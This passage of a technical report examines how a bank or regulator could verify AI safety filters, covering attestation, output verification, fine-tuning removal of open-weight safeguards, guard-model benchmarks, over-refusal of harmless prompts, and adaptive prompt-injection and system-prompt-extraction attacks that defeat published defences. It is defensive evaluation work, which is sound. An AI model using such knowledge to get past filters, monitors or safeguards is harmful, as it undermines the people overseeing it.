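A matching build shows what the program should be, but the bank could still run a different one. Remote attestation uses a secure processor to report which program a machine has loaded. The regulator sends the machine a random number. The processor computes a hash of the loaded program and signs the hash and the random number with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the examined version. The random number prevents the bank from replaying an old answer.

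The hash covers only what the processor measured. If the filter loads its rule file later and the measurement doesn't include that file, the bank can change every rule without changing the hash. The bank could also run the attested filter on one machine to answer the regulator and send its customers' messages to another. To prevent this, the attested program can hold the key for the customers' encrypted connection, so that no other machine can read their messages. Attestation doesn't show how well the filter works, since a processor can also attest a useless filter.

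The regulator also has to trust the chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker who interferes with a chip's design or manufacture. Nobody can patch such a flaw after the chip is delivered. In 2025, several research groups also published physical attacks that defeated the protections of widely used secure processors. Attestation is therefore better evidence that a remote attacker has not tampered with the machine than that its owner has not, because the owner can open the case. This matters if the regulator is concerned about the bank itself, since the bank owns the machine.

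#### Verification of outputs

An outsider can also check a model's outputs for signs of tampering. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how to confirm that a particular model produced a particular text. The checks are meant to catch an attacker who controls a server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers, but they would also expose a model that somebody had replaced or altered.

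The strongest check they describe is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an outsider confirm a calculation without repeating it. For models the size of LLaMA 2, producing one takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, so even a judge that answers with one word would need at least several minutes per message.

Repeating the calculation on a machine that the outsider trusts, with the same input, model and random seed, takes much less computation. Small rounding differences mean that even an honest operator's results won't always match exactly, so the check has to allow some variation. It can still be quite sensitive. Rinberg and colleagues cite a method that can detect almost perfectly, within 300 tokens of output, that the operator has compressed the model to 4 bits. A related method compares the model's internal values and needs as few as two tokens, but the operator has to record those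 values. For a filter that returns only "pass" or "block", the first method would probably need far more than 300 messages, because most verdicts are clear enough that the original and compressed models would agree.

The paper's own method limits the hidden information to less than 0.5% of what an attacker could otherwise send, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If these were rates per message, a million messages would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

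Checking a sample of verdicts may also miss small changes. Suppose an insider deletes a rule that affects one message in 10,000. If the regulator repeats the calculation for 300 random messages, the chance of finding a difference is only about 3%. The regulator would need about 30,000 messages to raise this to 95%. Test messages written for each rule would reveal the deletion, but they wouldn't reveal an added exception that passes any message containing a secret phrase. The regulator would discover that exception only by replaying a message that contained the phrase.

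### Safeguards in downloadable weights

All these tests assume that the bank controls the server. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them owns that copy. The owner can delete an external filter or never install it, and signatures and logs won't help because nobody else can check them. The copy keeps only the protections built into the weights. For example, the developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests or tried to remove dangerous knowledge from it. The owner can try to undo these protections by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on selected texts.

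Researchers measure resistance to such tampering by attempting it. They choose the training texts and limit the amount of training, often to a set number of steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of text. They then measure how much of the unwanted behaviour or knowledge has returned. They also check the model's general abilities, because an attacker gains little from a model that the extra training has ruined.

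Protections that developers add after the main training have done poorly in tests. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning could undo leading methods of removing knowledge within 16 steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported more success from filtering texts related to biological threats out of the data before training. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as the earlier methods withstood. The filtering didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

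This is a real improvement, but even the largest attack needed little computing power. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. A single data-centre GPU that manages 4 × 10^14 operations per second could do this in about nine hours. The experiment shows that the safeguard resists an attacker with modest computing power, but not whether it would resist a determined group with a thousand times as much. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, so an attacker who has the right documents may not need to retrain the model.

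Measurements of tamper-resistance can be unreliable. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined safeguards that had seemed durable and found that small changes in the attack could defeat them. In some cases, changing the random order of the training texts was enough. An attacker can try many variations and keep the best result, so a fair test reports the most successful attack, rather than an average, and how many attacks the testers tried.

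Some safety classifiers also have downloadable weights. The bank runs its copy of such a classifier on its own server, so it can protect and test that copy like any other file. An attacker who retrains another copy doesn't change the bank's, but can study the classifier for as long as they like without any refusals appearing in the bank's log.

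## Tests on fixed sets of prompts

The usual way to check whether a filter's verdicts are right is to run the filter once on a fixed set of prompts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, and count the mistakes. Repetition and tamper tests don't measure this. A published set of labelled prompts is called a benchmark. Benchmark scores are easy to quote and compare, but they depend heavily on which prompts are in the set.

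### Detection rate and false positive rate

Suppose the bank tests its filter on 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, and the filter blocks 470 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones. The detection rate, the share of harmful messages blocked, is 470/500, or 94%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless messages blocked, is 5/500, or 1%.

Neither rate means much without the other. A filter that blocks every message has a detection rate of 100%, and one that passes every message has a false positive rate of zero. At a false positive rate of 1%, a filter wrongly blocks 10,000 of every million harmless requests. The maker of a classifier can trade one rate for the other by moving the blocking threshold, so a vendor who quotes only the detection rate could have chosen almost any number.

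Many studies instead report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. Accuracy depends on the mix of prompts. A filter that blocks everything is 90% accurate on 900 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and 10% accurate if the proportions are reversed.

### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Most came from large developers such as Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new ones written for the study. A guard should have blocked 935 of the prompts and passed 510. (The paper's list of sources adds up to 100 more harmless prompts than that, but its accuracy figures fit the smaller total.)

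The table shows five of the ten models. The last row is a calculation for an imaginary filter that blocks everything.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts passed | Accuracy, all prompts | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 85.3% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 82.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
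| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 81.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49.9% | 65.7% | 55.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 48.4% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Blocks everything | 100% | 0% | 64.7% | 61.5% | 93.1% |

Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy but lost 57.2 percentage points on the new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, and Young suggests that such a model may be the better choice where a firm expects new attacks. That seems doubtful, because Granite caught only half of the harmful prompts and did not pass a third of the harmless ones. Seven of the ten models were less accurate overall than a hypothetical filter that blocks everything.

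Accuracy fell partly because a smaller share of the new prompts were harmless. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. LlamaGuard-3-8B passes most prompts, so most of its correct answers on the public set were for harmless prompts. It caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and, if it passed all ten new harmless ones, about 19% of the harmful new ones. Its accuracy therefore fell by 26 percentage points although its detection rate hardly changed. Qwen3Guard-8B's detection rate did drop, from about 90% to somewhere between 29% and 36%, depending on how many of the ten new harmless prompts it classified correctly.

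Chance can't explain a 57-point drop either. Young ran each prompt once with sampling switched on, so another run might have changed some verdicts, but the temperature was only 0.1. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points in either direction, far less than 57. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's 6.5-point drop is within that margin, so its performance may not have dropped at all.

### Why scores fall on new prompts

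One possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the test prompts, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. A guard that has learned the right labels for those prompts can score well on them without being able to classify new ones correctly. Young considers this likely but concedes that the study can't prove it.

The new prompts may also be harder. Many public prompts ask openly for something harmful, whereas most of the new ones put the request in a plausible professional setting. On the 28 prompts with a corporate setting, the ten models together were wrong 96.8% of the time. But the models were also wrong 56.9% of the time on the largest public collection of jailbreaks, which dates from 2022 and 2023, so those prompts still weren't easy for most guards after years in public.

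Some of the labels are also debatable. In one new prompt that a guard was supposed to block, a user asks which household chemicals people should never mix. In another, a customer wants to return a purchase late because of a death in the family. A guard trained to detect violence and weapons would pass both, arguably correctly. The study's annotators agreed closely with one another, but their labels may still not match the policies the guards were built to enforce.

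A tester could separate these explanations by writing new prompts that match the public ones in subject, style and difficulty. If the filter did much worse on the new prompts, that would suggest contamination.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested the related possibility that a classifier learns what a dataset looks like without memorising any particular prompt. He trained simple classifiers on the internal values of language models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. In the usual procedure, the classifier trains on one part of every dataset and is tested on the rest. Fomin compared this with training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out, for each dataset in turn.

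He measured the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The usual procedure gave 0.996 and the stricter one 0.912. The classifier ranked about 4 pairs in 1,000 wrongly when it had been trained on prompts from the same datasets as the test prompts, and about 88 when it hadn't.

Most of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. A classifier that recognises the style of an office email can correctly label a whole dataset of harmless emails without learning anything about attacks. Another of Fomin's classifiers identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. He doesn't attribute the gap to these shortcuts, because removing the ones he had identified made almost no difference. But the gap still shows that keeping the test prompts out of the training data isn't sufficient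 if both come from the same sources.

A detector's score can collapse simply because the test covers something it wasn't trained to detect. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the security firm ProtectAI had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts, and attributes the drop to memorisation. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of blocks that were correct. The unseen prompts came from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of 100 openly harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector, and it caught none of the plain harmful requests in his data either. ProtectAI had trained it to detect prompt injection, so the zero may only mean that the test measured a different task.

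### Which harmless prompts, and how many

False positive rates vary as much as detection rates. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), LlamaGuard-3-8B flagged an average of 0.06% of the user messages in five collections of ordinary harmless text. False positives are much more common on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound sensitive. *Exstill* (2026) reports rates between 7.2% and 90.5% for six guards on the benchmark's hardest prompts. The lowest rate is the developer's result for its own guard, so it needs independent confirmation. For a bank whose customers often write about fraud and stolen passwords, false positive rates on sensitive-sounding prompts matter more than rates on everyday chat.

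Tests of attacks often include no harmless prompts, and Zhang and colleagues argue for restoring them. They sent four chat models the JailbreakBench requests, first as plain text and then with the characters disguised. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones in plain text, but 99% of both when they were disguised. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests and only 30% of the disguised harmless ones. A test with only harmful prompts would have ranked Llama slightly above Qwen on the disguised requests, even though Llama had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

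A test that uses only harmful prompts can also miss an improvement. Zhang and colleagues compared three stages in the training of another model, Tülu 3. Between the first and last stages, its refusal rate for disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which on its own looks like a slight decline. But its refusal rate for disguised harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the difference between the two rates grew from 20 to 46 points.

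Tests of disguised attacks often seem to leave out harmless prompts. Of eleven papers on such attacks that Zhang and colleagues checked, only one reported how often models refused harmless requests in the same disguise. Their own evidence comes from four fairly small chat models and mostly one disguise. A second disguise gave different numbers, and Llama kept a difference of 18 points. The argument about harmless prompts still applies equally to separate filters.

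The number of harmless prompts matters too. If a vendor tests 100 and the filter blocks none, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 3% by the 3/n rule, or 30,000 wrongly blocked requests per million harmless ones.

### Errors in automated judges

When a test follows a request through to the model's answer, testers have to decide whether that answer is harmful. If there are thousands of answers, they usually use another language model to classify them. The filter looks worse than it is when this second model wrongly labels an answer harmful, and better than it is when the model misses a harmful one.

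*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with people. The researchers took 100 harmful requests, ran five kinds of attack on four open models, and used one automated judge to pick out the answers that looked harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these answers on a scale from refusal to full compliance. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 were harmful, so nearly four in five of the judge's alarms were false. (One sentence gives the percentages the other way round, but the counts fit the rest of the paper.)

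The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%, where guessing would have achieved 50%.

This result comes mostly from doubtful cases, because the first judge had already removed the clear refusals, so judges may still be useful on ordinary answers. Suppose a test produces 9,000 clear refusals and 1,000 doubtful answers, and a judge labels all of the refusals but only 55% of the doubtful answers correctly. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, which may be why earlier studies found that judges agreed well with people. The study also can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the ones it had passed.

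False alarms can greatly inflate an attack success rate. If a judge counts 60 successes in 100 attempts and only 22% of them are real, the true number is about 13. The inflation is greatest for attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a program that collects 10,000 harmless answers will get about ten false successes, and many studies count the attack as successful after the first.

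Other studies also found many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the answers to harmless requests that involved no attack, and it reported a successful attack in 61–70% of cases. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a person checked a judge's verdicts on 855 answers from AI agents with stored memories. The judge had missed 2 of the 177 unsafe answers but flagged 112 of the 678 safe ones, so 39% of its alarms were false.

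Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, compared seven judges on 37,660 answers to Chinese prompts. On prompts altered to hide their intent, no judge had both the highest detection rate and the lowest false positive rate. Several language models produced the reference labels and three experts checked samples of them, so the comparison may favour judges that make the same mistakes as those models. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, a weakness that matters for a bank.

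Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three judges all gave the same label in only about 22% of cases. Judges can also agree and be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some types of request on which they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. A safer method is to have people label random samples of flagged and unflagged answers, then use those labels to correct the totals for answers that were wrongly flagged or wrongly missed.

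### Reading a claim of "100% on benchmark X"

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report that the small guard model they built caught 4,413 of 4,417 prompt-injection attacks in Russian, a detection rate of 99.9%.

The attacks were Russian translations of prompts from an existing collection. The guard caught 99.9% of them, missing four, but it caught only 88% of the English versions, missing about 530. The 99.9% therefore supports a claim about Russian attacks of this kind, but it is little evidence of how well the guard detects prompt injection in general.

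The guard's makers assembled the Russian set of prompts themselves. They also ranked their guard against 34 others on 19 groups of tests, three of which were their own. It came third across all 19 groups and fifth across the 16 public ones. They have not released their own test sets, so outsiders can't rerun those tests.

At least 27.1% of the Russian set, about 1,200 prompts, overlapped with the guard's training data. Even if all four misses were among the other 3,200, the guard would still have detected about 99.9% of those, so the known overlap alone doesn't explain the score. But the true overlap may be larger, and Fomin's results suggest that training on similar prompts from the same source could raise the score even without exact copies.

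Studies differ in what they count as blocked. Oblakov and colleagues counted a verdict of "unsafe", though the customer's application decides whether to block the message. They left out prompts for which a guard gave no usable verdict, a choice that can greatly change the measured detection rate. In Young's study, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly blocked 49.9% of the harmful prompts and, according to another passage, let only 12.5% through. The remaining 38% were presumably outputs that Young's program couldn't read as a verdict. In some cases the guard had answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it. This guard's detection rate is about 87% if a bank treats unreadable outputs as blocks, and about 50% if it lets them through. Rapidflare's figure of 100% also included queries that only its chatbot had declined.

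A test set needs harmless prompts as well as attacks, to measure how often a filter blocks legitimate requests. The Russian attack set had none, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored higher on it than the guard did. Elsewhere, the guard's makers report a false positive rate of 1.6% on ordinary Russian requests and 26.8% across the whole suite of tests. One detector in Fomin's study caught 99.8% of the attacks but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts.

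Oblakov and colleagues disclose nearly all of this themselves, which makes their 99.9% more informative than an unexplained 100%.

### What a fixed test can show

Fixed tests work well as regression tests, which the bank can rerun after every update. They also expose gross weaknesses. One guard in Young's study caught only 4.5% of the harmful prompts, which is enough to reject it without testing it against a skilled attacker.

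Tests on fixed sets of prompts can also compare filters fairly if each filter gets the same prompts and has a similar false positive rate. Fomin set his own classifier's threshold so that it flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, close to LlamaGuard's 3.0%. LlamaGuard then caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests, while his classifier caught 64.7%. On jailbreaks, LlamaGuard caught only 28.9% and his classifier caught 59.5%. A single average across both kinds of prompt would have hidden this difference. The instructions that accompany each prompt also need care, since changing them raised one guard's accuracy in Young's study from 48.6% to 69.3%.

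A fixed test can't show that a filter resists attackers. A program that stored every prompt in a public benchmark along with its label would have a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero on that benchmark, but it would miss every attack that wasn't in it. Keeping the test prompts secret prevents this, but the prompts still stay the same when the filter refuses them, whereas an attacker would revise them.

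## Experiments with attackers who adapt

In an adaptive attack, a tester who knows how the defence works sends an attempt, studies the response and revises the next attempt accordingly. The tester continues until an attempt succeeds or a fixed budget runs out. The bank needs this kind of test for its claim about a tester with one customer account, 20 goals and 500 messages per goal.

One success refutes the claim. If every attempt fails, the bank learns only that this tester didn't find a way past the filter, and a better tester might. As in a tamper test, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the tester chose each attempt after seeing the results of the earlier ones.

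### Where the method comes from

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. This is now a general principle in computer security.

Small changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, and many research groups published defences against such changes. Anish Athalye and colleagues in 2018 and Florian Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 broke a series of these defences with attacks adapted to each one. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published advice on testing these defences, including checks that reveal when an attack has failed only because the tester ran it badly.

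### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that most developers of language model defences make the same mistake of testing them on fixed collections of old attacks, or with general attack programs that nobody has adjusted to the defence. The 14 researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The paper is on the programme of USENIX Security 2026, a major computer security conference.

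The researchers tested four kinds of defence: extra written instructions for the model, additional training, separate filters, and checks that depend on a secret the attacker is assumed not to know. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They used automated search, programs that learn from their own failures, and a contest for human testers. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to score highly without achieving its goal.

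Attack success rates often rose sharply when attackers adapted. One model, trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark and 96% under adaptive attack. For two defences that rely on written instructions, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers mostly kept each defence's original benchmark and measure of success.

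#### Results for filters

Four of the 12 defences were filters: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's commercial filter Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks. In each task, an AI agent reads emails, calendars and messages, some of which contain instructions planted by an attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The search program had up to 800 attempts in each of 80 scenarios, and after each attempt it received the filter's verdict and confidence score.

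The table gives the results for an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard text from the benchmark, and each success rate is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median attempts before success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
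| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard best illustrates why adaptive tests matter, because a tester who used only the fixed attack would have called it perfect. PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of even the fixed attack, so that attack was enough to show that they added little protection here.

The filters did make attacks harder. The median number of attempts rose from 13 without a filter to 46 with PIGuard. That increase understates the effect, because the median leaves out scenarios in which the search never succeeded. But 46 attempts is still well within the 500 messages per goal that the bank allows its tester.

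The filters that blocked more attacks also left the agent completing fewer of its ordinary tasks. With PIGuard or Protect AI, it completed 39% of them, compared with 74% without a filter. PromptGuard reduced the Gemini agent's completion rate by only two percentage points, which contradicts Nasr and colleagues' statement that all the filters substantially reduced usefulness.

The results also depend on the model behind the filter. Attacks succeeded in 75% of scenarios against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no filter, a lower rate than against the Gemini agent behind three of the four filters. Adding PIGuard lowered the rate for GPT-5 Mini to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates too, but they didn't test this.

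The results don't show that every possible defence fails, because the 12 defences are not a representative sample. The researchers left out agents that fix their plan before reading any outside data, because the attack would be guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These agents are among the designs most likely to have withstood the attack, though the researchers add that they can do only a limited range of tasks.

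#### The human testers and how the study counted success

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text, which an outside attacker usually can't do. But the organisers didn't tell them which defences, if any, were running, so in that respect they knew less than an adaptive attacker as defined.

Nasr and colleagues could compare the contest with the automated search in 29 scenarios. The people succeeded in 100% of them, meaning that at least one person succeeded in each, and the search succeeded in 69%. A large group can reach 100% even if each member has only a small chance of success, whereas the search had only one run per scenario. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

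Success rates are much lower when measured per submission. Against PromptGuard, between 1.0% and 23.8% of submissions succeeded, depending on the agent's model. Against Protect AI's detector, the range was 0.0% to 32.5%. The 0.0% may be rounded; otherwise it would seem to contradict the claim that people succeeded everywhere. The contest also counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the user's task as well as the attacker's, which is a stricter rule than the one used for the main results.

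The share of submissions that succeed is also a poor way to compare defences. For five of the six models, that share was higher with PromptGuard on than with no defence. It is more likely that people brought texts that had already worked in the undefended version, or that different people attempted the two versions, than that the filter helped the attackers.

The pooled 100% is the better measure if attackers share what they find, which they can do when the same text works for everybody. The individual figures are better if the bank is worried about a single dishonest customer.

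### An output check with no recorded leaks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) seems to point the other way. In the study, an output check in ordinary program code allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke.

The researchers put three secrets into a chatbot's instructions: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. A second language model tried to extract them. It sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and used the chatbot's replies to write the next ten. Both systems ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off.

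After 25 rounds, most defences still looked fairly good. The researchers then continued until a reply scored at least 0.9 on their scale from 0 to 1, which in effect required it to reveal all three secrets. Written security rules lasted 49 rounds. Putting security rules at both the start and end of the instructions lasted 277 rounds, or about 2,770 messages. The highest score against that version in the first 25 rounds was 0.05, so a short test would have greatly overstated its strength.

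The output check blocked any reply that contained text from the chatbot's instructions. It ran three times for 500 rounds, both alone and combined with all the other defences, and no reply scored above zero. (Six runs of 5,000 messages make 30,000 attacks, not the 15,000 that the paper gives for all six, so 15,000 may be the figure for each version.)

#### What the check could and could not detect

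The researchers detected leaks in almost the same way as the check blocked them, by looking for exact text. If a reply had contained a secret in encoded or reworded form, it would have passed the check, and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of future work. The count of zero leaks therefore shows that the check reliably blocked exact copies, but secrets could still have leaked in other forms.

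The scoring also affected the attack, because in each round the attacking program kept its highest-scoring messages and revised them. A message that drew out a disguised secret would have scored zero, so its score would have given the program no basis for keeping it. Every message scored zero against the output check, so the scores did not distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. This makes the 500 rounds a much weaker test of the output check than of the other defences. The attacker also had no access to the check's code, and the study covered only single messages, not multi-turn conversations.

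Deep and colleagues give no false positive rate for the check. If it blocks any text from the instructions, it could block harmless replies that repeat an ordinary phrase from them. Blocking only the three secrets would avoid this.

Six of the seven authors work at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. The abstract recommends restricting sensitive AI systems to trusted staff until "tools like Swept AI" have verified their defences. The company stands to gain more from the conclusion that firms need long adaptive tests than from the success of the output check, but both results still need independent replication.

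#### Why the two studies do not conflict

The filters that Nasr and colleagues broke had to recognise malicious instructions, which can take countless forms, whereas the output check only had to recognise particular strings. Exact rules can check a reply for a given string, or for some other narrow properties, regardless of how the request is worded.

Determinism does not explain the difference. Deep and colleagues also tested an input filter that combined fixed patterns with a language model judge. It was the first defence to break in the long test, after 39 rounds, even though its patterns are as deterministic as the output check. The patterns failed because they were an attempt to list every suspicious way of asking. This result agrees with those of Nasr and colleagues.

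The claim that every defence relying on the model broke is also slightly too strong. Deep and colleagues tested a combination of all the defences except the output check. In 5,000 attacks, 23 replies leaked something, but none contained an exact copy of a secret. The highest score was 0.10, and an exact copy would have scored 0.30. The combination included the input filter's fixed patterns, so it did not rely on the model alone, but it still lasted much longer than its parts did alone. Whether it would have survived a better attacker is unknown.

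The output check would be a good way for the bank to stop a chatbot from repeating a known password word for word. It wouldn't detect a request for help deceiving the bank, and the test doesn't show that it would stop an attacker who asks for the password in a disguised form. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of the model's instructions wherever possible.

### Several rounds and several attackers

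More rounds can help an attacker even when the defender starts afresh each time. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li used language models to attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw the agent's earlier responses, but the agent had no memory of earlier attempts. The attack success rate was 0–1% when counting only the first round and 8.3–19.0% with 15 rounds.

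This shows that a test with one attempt per scenario can miss a lot, but the rise alone doesn't show that adapting helped. An attacker with an independent 1% chance of success in each round would succeed at least once in 15 rounds about 14% of the time without learning anything. A tester could separate the effect of adapting from the effect of repeated attempts by comparing 15 adaptive rounds with 15 unrelated first attempts.

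Three attacking models together also found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. As defenders, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall failure rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but different weaknesses. In one scenario, the attack succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. Each of these two figures seems to come from only 15 attempts, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (36–80% and 1–30%). The intervals don't overlap, but this is weaker evidence of a difference because the scenario was picked out from 21.

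*Adaptive Adversaries* measures attack success with programs that check whether the agent revealed forbidden information or took a forbidden action, which avoids the errors of language model judges. Its results concern agents rather than separate filters, so the bank could reuse the method but not the percentages.

### An attack tailored to each guard

Another test gave the attacker far more information. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a filter called LADE, which decides whether a request is harmful from the probabilities a chat model gives to the first token of its answer. The paper compared LADE with four guard models under a standard automated attack and under a version tailored to each guard. In the tailored version, the attacker had full access to the guard's internal workings and could test up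 to 25,600 candidate texts for each of 50 harmful prompts.

| Guard | Detected under the standard attack | Detected under the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

Llama-Guard-4-12B's accuracy fell from 0.917 to 0.000. The first figure can't come from 50 prompts, because 45 detections would give 0.900 and 46 would give 0.920. It matches a result elsewhere in the paper that probably covers 300 prompts, so the two figures may come from different sets of prompts. This hardly affects the conclusion, because a guard that detects about nine in ten attacks would almost never miss 50 in a row by chance.

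These percentages measure only whether the guard flagged the prompt. A prompt the guard missed counts as a failure even if the chat model refused it. The figures therefore don't show how often tailored attacks would produce a harmful answer.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their filter is "not fully robust to adaptive attacks". They state that their evaluation covers a single white-box attack, meaning one with full access to the defence, and doesn't establish robustness to all adaptive attacks. In a further experiment in the same paper, the original LADE detected 24% of the prompts under a stronger attack. A version with added examples of earlier evasions detected 48%, but in a related test the additions raised the false positive rate from 2.22% to 5.42%.

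LADE may have done better only because the attack was worse at finding its weaknesses than those of the other guards, so the result doesn't prove that its design is safer. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, found signs of this problem at Google DeepMind. They tested eight defences with three kinds of attack, developing each attack first against the undefended model and then against the defended one. The second, adaptive version did worse than the first in eight of the 24 cases. They suspect that some defences give the attacking program confusing feedback without being secure. Testers should therefore run both versions and report the more successful one.

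### Is a fully informed attacker realistic?

A vendor could object that these tests are unfair because real attackers rarely have the filter's weights, its confidence scores or unlimited computing power. A live filter can also return a plain refusal, slow down repeated requests and lock accounts. On this view, a 90% success rate in a laboratory doesn't mean that 90% of attacks on the bank would succeed.

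That last point is correct, and Nasr and colleagues would agree. They write that they wanted to find out whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. A bank also needs to know how hard it is. Shi and colleagues note that most defences for AI systems work by making attacks harder, even if an attack remains possible in theory.

The objection is weaker about knowledge, because attacks often succeeded without knowledge of the defence. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs an agent a second time with a hidden harmless task and compares the actions. It assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the hidden task. An automated search with no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases against a Llama model, and full knowledge raised this to 95%. The contest participants also succeeded without knowing which defences they faced.

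Knowing how a filter works probably helps an attacker much more against the output check. An attacker who knows that this check searches for exact text also knows what it can't detect. Deep and colleagues' attacker didn't have this information.

The usual reply to the vendor is that a design rarely stays secret. Deep and colleagues mention that outsiders extracted the hidden instructions of the chatbots Bing Chat, from Microsoft, and My AI, from Snapchat, in 2023. The reply is even stronger for guard models with downloadable weights, including the four that Lee and colleagues compared with LADE, because an attacker can study a copy in private. Locking accounts doesn't prevent this private study, but the attacker still has to try the resulting attack on the live system.

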